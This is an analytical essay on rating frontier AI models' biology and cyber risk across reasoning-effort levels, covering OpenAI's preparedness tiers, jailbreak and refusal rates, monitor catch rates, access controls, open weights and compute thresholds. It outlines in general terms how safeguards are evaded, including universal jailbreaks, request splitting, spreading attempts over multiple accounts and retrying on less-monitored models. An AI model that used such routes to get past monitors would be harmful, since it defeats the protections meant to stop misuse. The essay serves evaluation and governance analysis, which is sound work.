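In August 2025 OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, its reasoning model, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. When it announced the rating, OpenAI did not mention gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT, so the rating appears to cover only one mode.

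A safety tier based only on capability may not reflect how easily a model can be jailbroken. gpt-5-thinking, which was rated High, resisted jailbreaks better than the faster gpt-5-main. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, gpt-5-thinking produced disallowed output in 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2.2 to 6.6 per cent for gpt-5-main. The prompts concerned crime, violence, hate and sexual content, so these results don't show that gpt-5-main would have given useful help with a pathogen.

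Three months later, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High", without separating Instant from Thinking. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.5 Instant was its first Instant model rated High. The two statements are consistent only if the GPT-5.1 rating was meant for Thinking alone. An outsider could not tell from the rating whether Instant had the right safeguards.

OpenAI also changed how it handled its most compute-intensive setting, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. It did not repeat its safety evaluations in this setting for GPT-5, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". For GPT-5.5, it generally did the same, but tested the Pro setting separately where it judged that the extra compute could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This criterion is sensible, but it requires guessing the effect of the extra compute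 before anyone has measured it.

With GPT-5.6, in June 2026, OpenAI began plotting scores as a curve across effort levels instead of reporting a single number. Readers can use the curve to apply any of the four rules, at least for the levels it covers, but it doesn't determine which point should count.

### The rule of August 2026

OpenAI stated its choice most clearly when it updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT that August. It ran safety evaluations, which cover areas such as disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, to reflect "the vast majority of usage". It ran capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound.

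Later in the same document, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound. Both descriptions can be right, because customers can't choose a higher effort setting than the one tested, which makes the results an upper bound for effort, but they are still a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompts, further training, longer runs or another scaffold.

The table shows how the two models did on the tests for the High threshold and on the cyber range.

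| Test, at maximum effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above threshold | Above threshold |
| ProtocolQA | Below (44.14%, threshold 54%) | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, refusals counted as correct | Above | Above (82.97%, threshold 80%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Above | Above |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Above (97.06%) | Above |
| CVE-Bench | Above | Below |
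| Cyber range, scenarios passed | 10 of 12 | 8 of 13 |

OpenAI treated both models as High in biology and in cybersecurity. In biology, both scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. The case for rating Luna High was weaker in cybersecurity, where it missed the threshold on CVE-Bench and passed fewer range scenarios than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which passed nine. Its High rating there was therefore partly a judgement, and a cautious one, because Luna was about to become the default for people who don't pay.

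"Maximum effort" also doesn't specify the number of attempts. OpenAI averaged single attempts on CVE-Bench, allowed four on a protein-binding test and gave each range scenario 16 trials. It used single attempts on CVE-Bench because it wanted to know how cheaply a model finds flaws and whether the model could avoid monitors that look for repeated attempts. But two companies could both report results at maximum effort even if one allowed 16 times as many attempts as the other.

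Using the maximum setting did not make up for poor tests. In August, OpenAI decided that Sol was not Critical in biology based on two tests it later retired: the protein-binding test, on which Sol scored 5.27 per cent against a threshold of 30, and the DNA-design test. OpenAI skipped the third test, on virus shells, because Sol had already scored below the threshold on two of the three. The July version's score on the virus-shell test, also below the threshold, is better support for the decision.

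OpenAI did not test the August models for AI self-improvement. It relied instead on Sol performing similarly to the July version on several general evaluations.

### The two empty cells

The August rule covers refusal at the lowest effort and capability at the highest, two of the four cells in the earlier table. It omits capability at the effort most people use and refusal when the model reasons at length.

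The rule therefore combines measurements from two different modes. With r again the refusal rate and a the model's ability, it supports this estimate of the chance that a harmful request gets useful help:

H(rule) = (1 − r(low)) × a(high)

No user encounters that combination, but it is still a safe upper limit for every effort level if neither ability nor refusals get worse as effort increases. For most models, ability meets this condition on average. Refusals meet it less reliably, because some models with little safety training refuse less often after they reason.

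OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show that combining one model's refusal rate with another's ability can overstate or understate risk. Instant failed to refuse hard biology requests more often than Thinking did, so combining Instant's refusal rate with Thinking's ability would overstate the risk from Thinking by a factor of 2.8. On cyber cases from real use, Instant failed less often, and the same combination would understate the risk by a factor of 3.3. Instant and Thinking are different models, and one model may behave more consistently across two effort levels, but only a refusal test at high effort could establish that.

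In its August results for disallowed content, OpenAI compared Sol with Luna and earlier Instant models. Sol avoided disallowed output in 95.9 per cent of challenging cases about violent crime and 99.7 per cent of those about non-violent crime. The results did not include Sol at higher effort, so readers cannot tell whether its answers become more or less safe when a subscriber raises the effort level.

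OpenAI said it used the lowest setting because that reflects most usage, a reason that suits some harms better than others. For self-harm or emotional dependence, the number of people affected matters a great deal, and most of them use the default. Severe misuse comes from a few people, who have a strong reason to choose the highest setting. Testing at high effort is therefore more important for refusals about pathogens and exploits than for most other refusals.

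The missing capability score at low effort matters less for choosing the tier, because the maximum-effort score is usually enough to set it. But without the low-effort score, nobody can check a claim that the fast default is safe enough for lighter safeguards. Measuring either missing score would take little compute for written questions and single requests, but repeating long cyber runs at every effort level would take more.

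OpenAI stated the rule for one release, which does not commit it to using the same method for the next. In November it was still assigning tiers to named models rather than to effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes at length, treats both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, and it was the first model OpenAI released to the public to do so.

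### Other developers and the EU Code

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is close to a maximum-effort rule. It calls for testing with the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The stated aim is to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get out of the system. The August rule for capabilities follows from this text, but the rule for refusals does not.

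The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 also based assessments on what an attacker could do. They called for tests on models without safety training and for estimates of what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Six months of accumulated progress in such methods was grounds for a new assessment. That clause covers the risk that a model becomes more dangerous after release as people learn to use it better, which a rating at today's maximum effort would miss.

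In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed to give models suitable scaffolding so that the tests also covered the systems people were likely to build with them. In principle, this includes systems that go beyond a model's selectable effort settings, such as a product that runs one model many times in parallel.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For dangerous biology and chemistry, its main condition for release was that the system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. That limits willingness, so a very capable model and a weak one could both pass. Since xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covered the Thinking and Non-Thinking configurations, its practice came nearer to rating each mode as deployed. The weakness of this approach is that a jailbreak can remove the only thing it measures.

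The general wording in these documents lets evaluators choose the inference budget. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more explicit about compute but sets no figure. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model. The Code lists adapting test-time (inference) compute as one of these methods. Signatories also agree to give evaluation teams enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.

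Two requirements in the Code favour opposite ends of the effort scale. Elicitation has to match what the relevant misusers could manage, which favours high effort and large budgets. It also has to match the context in which the company expects people to use the model, which would include a low-effort default if that is what most people get. Together, the requirements support measuring capability at both ends, because testing only the default would not meet the first and testing only the maximum would arguably not meet the second.

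### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a setting in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer and follow several lines of thought at once. Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 but released Gemini 3 Deep Think without one. Critics objected that Google had released a more capable system with no safety results of its own.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models, disagreed in June 2026. He replied that the mistake came earlier, when the base model was released without being tested across a range of inference budgets. He said the results of such tests would already have covered what Deep Think could do.

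Brown reasonably replies that the danger from high-budget use begins when the base model becomes available. A capable customer does not have to wait for Google to sell a parallel mode, and can get some of the same benefit by running 50 copies of the base model and having another copy compare the answers. A separate card for Deep Think, published months later, would document part of the danger after it had begun.

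This reply succeeds, though, only if the earlier tests reached the new mode's budget with a scaffold about as good as the new mode's. A curve that stops at one-tenth of that budget, or that comes from a crude scaffold, leaves the new mode untested. The two modes must also share the same weights, because the base model's curve doesn't describe a model that was trained further for the new mode. Refusals need a separate check, because capability scores don't measure them.

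The critics' demand is easier for outsiders to enforce because they can see at once whether a card exists. Judging whether an old curve covers a new product requires token counts that companies rarely publish. A short notice would satisfy both sides if it gave the new mode's budget, showed where that budget falls on the base model's curve, and reported new refusal results. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-5 when it explained why it had not repeated its safety evaluations in the parallel setting, which let readers assess its reasoning.

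### Forecasting what $10 million could buy

*Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of Brown's talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. It proposes reporting performance against compute and changing preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. To avoid paying for the largest runs, Brown has also suggested measuring the model at small budgets and extrapolating to its performance with $10 million of compute.

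For a test with 100 tasks, attempting each task once at each of four budgets, $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, would cost about $111,000, whereas attempting each task once with a budget of $10 million would cost $1 billion.

Extrapolation needs a formula for the curve. A straight line against the logarithm of the budget fits some results well over a limited range, but it eventually predicts a success rate above 100 per cent. An S-shaped curve avoids that:

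S(B) = L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ B)))

B is the budget in dollars, a and b set the position and steepness of the curve, and L is the plateau, the highest score the model can reach at any budget. If L is 50 per cent, the model can never solve half the tasks.

It may be almost impossible to estimate L from results at small budgets. The next table compares two invented models that follow this formula. One has a plateau of 100, with a = −2.94 and b = 0.75, and the other has a plateau of 50, with a = −2.28 and b = 0.96.

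| Budget per attempt | Score with a plateau of 100 (%) | Score with a plateau of 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| $10 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| $100 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| $1,000 | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| $10 million | 90.9 | 49.4 |

At spending levels up to $1,000, the two models' scores never differ by more than 1.5 percentage points. With 100 tasks, a score near 20 per cent has a standard error of about four points, so these differences are too small to distinguish the models. At $10 million, one model scores nearly twice as high as the other.

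Some plateaus are real, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on AISI's simulated corporate network. The clearest evidence of steady gains in cyber also covers only a small part of the spending range up to $10 million. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 for an average attempt, and $10 million is a million times as much, or about 20 more doublings.

### Sudden gains and year-long tasks

Extrapolation can also underestimate what a model can do. On AISI's 32-step network attack, full successes appeared only at large budgets, so runs with small budgets would all have scored zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. A forecast for a long task therefore needs to measure partial progress of a kind that leads to completing the task.

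Rare successes cause a similar problem. Suppose a model fails a task 1,000 times in a row at $10 an attempt. The true chance of success could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule that puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of attempts. An attacker with $10 million could afford a million attempts. Even with a chance of one in a million each time, at least one would succeed with a probability of

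1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

If the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, a model's failure in $10,000 of attempts is weak evidence about what $10 million could achieve. It is much better evidence if the model fails for the same reason each time, which an evaluator can check by reading the run records.

Evaluators also have almost no data to fit a curve to for tasks that would take a person a year. The longest task in the suite AISI used for its published time horizons took a human expert 12 hours. A year of work, at around 2,000 hours, is more than 160 times as long. It involves changing plans, waiting for results and keeping track of decisions made months earlier, and a model's record on 12-hour tasks may reveal little about how well it would handle these.

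Most of a $10 million budget spent over a year would also have to pay for a different kind of run, in which many agents work at once. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and output costs $30 per million tokens. A single copy running nonstop for a year would write about 3.2 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $95,000. Re-reading its history would raise the cost, perhaps by several times, but one agent would still be unlikely to spend $10 million. Many agents have to divide the work and avoid repeating each other, and cheap runs with a single agent don't test whether they can.

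The forecasts can still help set a tier, because a tier requires much less precision than a score. If the threshold were 40 per cent, both invented models would exceed it at $10 million and the plateau would not matter. If it were 60 per cent, the cheap runs would not settle whether a model would exceed it. The cautious course is to rate the model by the highest forecast that the data cannot rule out, and let the developer pay for larger runs if it wants to argue for a lower tier. In the example, a further round at $10,000 per attempt would cost $1 million and produce a score of about 51 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for the other, a gap of around two standard errors. The evaluator should publish the forecast before that round, so that others can see whether the method works.

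### Matching the budget to the threat

Using the same budget to test for every danger would be hard to defend, because the thresholds concern different people. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices. A novice might pay for a subscription and ask questions for months, but is unlikely to run a thousand agents and could not tell which of a thousand protocols was right. A reasonable test for that threshold is to run the ordinary product at maximum effort and allow many follow-up questions.

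Cyber attacks are different because a government or a large criminal group could spend millions of dollars on one, and the target's response shows which attempts worked. Tests for the Critical threshold should therefore go well beyond the highest effort setting offered, as OpenAI's did when its experts gave GPT-6 Astra up to 64 subagents and more than a day to attack a browser. The result would be more useful if the company also published how much the successful attack cost.

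For AI self-improvement, the most important user is the developer. It pays cost price for computation, can run its own models at settings it never sells, and may consider $10 million a modest sum for a research project. It would learn little about what the model can do inside the company from a rating based on the deployed product. The case for testing and forecasting at very large budgets is strongest for self-improvement, but the tasks are also among the longest and hardest to score.

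A fast mode can take its safety tier from high-effort tests of the deliberative mode if the two share weights and users can switch between them. A lower tier would require evidence that users can't switch, along with capability and refusal scores for the fast mode itself. If the fast mode has its own weights, the evaluator has to test those at high effort too, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Instant.

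## How defaults, effort limits and safeguards can be set for each mode

Once a model has a safety tier, the company hosting it still has to decide how much the model reasons by default, who can change that, and which checks run at each setting. OpenAI, whose choices are the best documented, varies its safeguards by model and by user, but hardly at all by reasoning effort.

### Five controls

| Control | Risk it reduces | How a user could get the same capability anyway |
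|---|---|---|
| Default effort | Stronger help for people who never change a setting | Move the slider, or pick another model |
| Who may raise the effort | Stronger help for free or anonymous users | Buy a subscription, or put many questions to the fast mode |
| Caps on tokens or parallel attempts | Long automated attacks and repeated guessing | Spread the work over several sessions or accounts |
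| Which monitors run | Harmful answers that the model fails to refuse | Split the request into harmless-looking parts, or use a model with fewer monitors |
| Who must prove identity | Anonymous use of the most sensitive capabilities | Take over an approved account, or download an open model |

The default effort level is the easiest control for the company to change and the easiest for users to get around. It mostly affects casual misuse and the company's computing bill. Reserving high effort for subscribers deters misuse a little more, because paying users leave billing details and have something to lose if the company closes their account.

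Token caps can make long attacks much harder, since no model finished AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens. But an agent can save what it has learned and continue in a new session, so the cap has to apply to a user's total use over weeks rather than to a single conversation. Such a cap also hinders defenders, who need equally long runs to search a large program for flaws.

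A cap on attempts per account works only if it is hard to open more accounts. Suppose each attempt at an exploit has a 1 per cent chance of success and the company allows each account 20 attempts a day. A user with one account then has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in a day, and a user with ten accounts has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Subscriptions already include a loose cap of this kind. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) warned subscribers that higher effort would use up their allowance sooner. The allowance limits how many hard questions a person can ask, but it doesn't lower the quality of the answers they get before it runs out.

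### ChatGPT's change of August 2026

In July 2026 only paying users could choose GPT-5.6 Sol. People on the free plan and on Go, the $8 plan, could use the mid-sized Terra in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but their ordinary chats stayed on an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant on 6 August. Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna with a "Think" button, and Plus and Pro users got an updated Sol with the effort slider. OpenAI said the same model now produced both their Instant answers and longer reasoning.

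Since then, users have chosen the effort level themselves on whichever model their plan provides. OpenAI rates both models High in biology and cybersecurity, so even free users got a High-rated model and a way to make it reason for longer. Keeping free users on low effort would have done little for safety in biology, where fast models already answer knowledge questions about as well as deliberative ones.

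Free users also got unlimited text chats, subject to what OpenAI calls "abuse guardrails", and this change may matter more than the button. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI expects a would-be attacker to probe persistently and to need repeated troubleshooting over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow this process, which a message limit would also slow.

The slider has little effect on long cyber attacks because it applies only to chat. Codex and Work, where an agent can run commands for hours, kept the July versions of the models.

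### One request at four settings

OpenAI's monitors restrict some dual-use laboratory help that ChatGPT has not learned to refuse. OpenAI lists troubleshooting as one example, which would include explaining why an experiment with a respiratory virus failed.

A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the safety reasoner, compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol also has activation classifiers, which check the numbers inside the network, as it writes, for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If they find one, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it. If the same account keeps requesting such content, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, move it to stricter blocking, or ban it.

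The August models use the safeguards that OpenAI developed for their July counterparts, which gives the following picture.

| | Luna, default | Luna, Think | Sol, Instant | Sol, Extra High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic classifier and safety reasoner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
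| Safe responses to severe biology requests, model alone | 93.7% | Not published | 95.4% | Not published |

The percentages come from OpenAI's August document. Their place in the table assumes that OpenAI's rule of testing safety at the lowest effort also covered these tests. OpenAI describes no safeguard that switches on when a user moves the slider. More effort changes how well the model judges the request and how good its help would be, but the checks around the model stay the same.

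In OpenAI's tests of the July system, those monitors caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases. If their errors were independent of the model's, 0.33 per cent of severe requests to Luna would get a prohibited answer (the 6.3 per cent that Luna answers, times the 5.2 per cent that the monitors miss), as would 0.24 per cent of those to Sol. The true rates are probably higher, because a request that gets past the model may also get past a monitor. With GPT-5.5 on hard biology requests, monitors stopped only 73 to 85 per cent of the prohibited answers. At 73 per cent, the rates would be 1.7 per cent for Luna and 1.2 per cent for Sol.

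The monitors are weaker against cyber attacks, with a catch rate of 80.6 per cent. OpenAI worries less about single misses in cyber because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new trick for each turn would soon give up. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because it works on many requests without changes. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected to find more.

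### Uniform or tailored safeguards

Giving every model the full set of safeguards is simple, and it leaves no lightly guarded model for attackers to look for. It also takes money and time. Developers have to train activation classifiers separately for each model, and a monitor adds proportionally more expense and delay to a short answer than to a long one. A two-second check doubles the wait for a two-second reply and adds about 3 per cent to the wait for a one-minute one. A company that wants its free mode to be quick and cheap therefore has the most to gain from trimming the checks on that mode.

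Safeguards also lead models to refuse some harmless requests, though this is becoming less common. GPT-5.4 Thinking refused 30.4 per cent of harmless questions about advanced biology, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 8.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna each refused 1.1 per cent. These figures exclude harmless answers that the monitors block. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but admits that they also hinder legitimate users.

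A lighter set of safeguards is defensible if the model is weak enough to make up for it. With r and a again the refusal rate and the ability, and d the share of prohibited answers that monitors stop, the remaining risk per request is

(1 − r) × (1 − d) × a

Luna can be allowed to let through more harmful requests than Sol, but only in proportion to its lower ability. It passed 61.5 per cent of scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range against Sol's 83.3 per cent, which would allow it about a third more misses. However, the refusal results conflict on which model fails more often. On cyber cases from real use, Luna on its own failed 2.6 per cent of the time and Sol 0.1 per cent, but on synthetic cases Luna failed 0.3 per cent of the time and Sol 1.8 per cent.

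Leaving out Luna's activation classifiers is harder to justify in biology, where it slightly outscored Sol on the tacit-knowledge questions and failed severe requests about 1.4 times as often. OpenAI has not published how well the monitors work on each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether Luna's are good enough. Luna is also the model that people can use for free without message limits, and a banned user loses nothing by opening another free account.

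Uniform safeguards also have a weakness, because a jailbreak that gets past a shared monitor gets past it on every model. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for such attacks. With blocking switched off, the best attack left Sol almost as capable as before: it solved 83.0 per cent of CyberGym tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without the attack. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. It makes sense to run the same basic checks on every model and add different ones to the strongest, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Luna's biology results are a reason to add the extra checks to Luna as well.

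Two other gaps in the safeguards come from convenience. First, when Sol's safeguards block a request in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can retry it on a less capable model. This helps users whose harmless requests were blocked, such as a student asking about homework, but it may also pass a harmful request to a model with fewer monitors. The second model's monitors should therefore take the first block into account when they review the request. Second, OpenAI added a monitor for GPT-6 Astra that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, but this monitor doesn't run on the older Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

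With Astra, OpenAI also began to tailor safeguards to the user. It trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers higher risk. Those accounts lose most dual-use cyber help, and other users avoid the extra refusals. However, a new account has no history that OpenAI can use to judge its risk.

### Routing sensitive conversations

A provider can also change the effort level when a conversation turns sensitive. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some ChatGPT conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had chosen. Using more effort is easy to justify for distress, because the person wants help and a more careful answer is better.

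Misuse is harder to handle because the reasoning model may refuse more reliably but is also more useful when it doesn't refuse. With GPT-5.5, routing risky requests to the reasoning model would have reduced failures in biology but increased them in cybersecurity, where Instant was safer. A router would also miss some risky requests. OpenAI's later monitor recognised 87.7 per cent of high-risk biology prompts. A router with that detection rate would have cut the failure rate on hard biology requests from Instant's 51.9 per cent to about 23 per cent before any monitoring. Most of the remaining prohibited answers would have come from the more capable reasoning model.

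Routing only the safety judgement to a reasoning model avoids this problem. The safety reasoner already does this by reasoning about whether a response is allowed while the fast model writes it. The user gets a more careful decision about the request without getting a more capable assistant.

### Restricted access

Identity checks let a company offer verified users help that it would refuse to others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a scheme in February. By April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. High refusal rates were one reason for the shift. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into them across the leading models.

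In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. Blue raised the share of proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a flaw) that Astra completed from 2.4 to 92 per cent, and the share of red-teaming tasks (authorised mock attacks) from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. No published change in reasoning effort has changed a cyber score by nearly as much. Blue still limits Astra, which fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work outside the tier's intended scope.

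GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could "supercharge cyberattacks". According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation needs Daybreak Red status, a further approval, single sign-on and multi-factor authentication to use it.

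GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same scaffold. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a security-tuned version of Astra, which any ChatGPT subscriber can use. Somebody who jailbreaks Astra may therefore get much of the same help without applying for access, so the restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber work only as well as Astra's safeguards. A thief could also take over an approved account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model and that the login rules are meant to reduce.

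### Open weights and the price of inference

All of these controls depend on the provider running the model. With open weights, the user runs it and can leave out the monitors, caps and identity checks. A developer could release a model without a high effort setting, but users could still force it to reason for longer or run it many times, limited only by the cost of computation.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this limit could become serious. The developer pays for ability that comes from training, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, but each user has to pay for long reasoning on every task. Ord concluded that open models would then be less attractive to users and less dangerous, and that a closed model's weights would be less valuable to a thief. If inference per task rose a hundredfold, the same chips could also run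 only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

The argument that cost limits misuse is strongest for large-scale attacks, because someone who wants to attack ten thousand companies at once has to pay for every run. Someone who needs only one exploit can pay for far fewer runs, and at about $10 each, the average AISI paid for a long cyber attempt, cost is no obstacle to a criminal.

Falling prices weaken it further. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for various benchmarks ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The table applies some of these rates to a task that needs $1 million of inference today.

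| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (Epoch AI's lowest) | $111,000 | $12,300 |
| 27-fold (Ruiloba Portilla's weighted average, without an outlying group) | $37,000 | $1,400 |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's median) | $20,000 | $400 |
| 73-fold (Ruiloba Portilla's median) | $13,700 | $190 |

Even at the slowest rate, a task that only a government could casually afford becomes affordable to a small gang in two years. But these rates are very uncertain and may not apply to dangerous tasks. Much of the fall in cost also comes from newer models that need less computation for the same score. Downloaded weights don't improve, so their owner gains only from cheaper hardware and better software. Users of open models get the full reduction only if developers keep releasing new ones.

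Ord's argument therefore implies a delay, probably of a year or two for any given capability, before most people who hold the weights can afford the inference needed to use it. Defenders can use that time to fix software. A second version of Ord's essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, claims only that open weights would become "somewhat" less important.

### Laws that sort models by training compute

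Some laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶. Such a threshold applies to the weights, so the fast and deliberative modes of one model are always on the same side of it, and a company can't avoid it by lowering the default effort. However, a model below the threshold may perform like one above it when it reasons for long enough.

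Ord gives a rule of thumb for the exchange, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained on 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained on about 10^26.8. Its training compute would fall below both thresholds, but it would perform like a model well above them.

Ruiloba Portilla tested this on published benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that proposes an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and in every period the gains from extra tokens eventually levelled off. A model with a tenth of the training compute could match a larger one on GPQA Diamond, but it needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla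 estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much, which agrees with Ord's rule. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so inference may be a somewhat better substitute than this estimate suggests.

The plateaus are more favorable to the thresholds, because a small model can't gain three orders of magnitude if extra tokens stop helping after a factor of about a hundred. But the study compares the best models in each group, doesn't vary one model's budget over a wide range, and includes no hacking tests. Most of AISI's cyber curves were still rising when the budget ran out, so a plateau on science questions may not carry over to cyber tasks.

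Using inference to produce training data can also keep a model below a legal compute threshold. A developer can have a slow, expensive mode solve many problems, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The final training run could stay below the threshold even though its data took a great deal of computation to produce, unless the law also counts that computation. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that laboratories run this cycle for language models, but cheaper inference makes it easier.

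Lawmakers could lower the training-compute threshold to allow for models that use more inference. By Ord's rule, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to cover every model that could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model by using a hundred times the usual inference, and it would then cover many harmless models too. Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, although most new models now have that training. Counting users' inference toward the threshold would be worse, because whether a model was regulated would depend on how long an answer its owner asked for.

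Regulators can still use training compute as a first filter, because they can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. They should use it to choose which models get a full test at a large inference budget, then base further decisions on the test results. A law also needs a way to cover models below the compute threshold. The AI Act as adopted lets the European Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other evidence, and a high score at a large inference budget would be good evidence.
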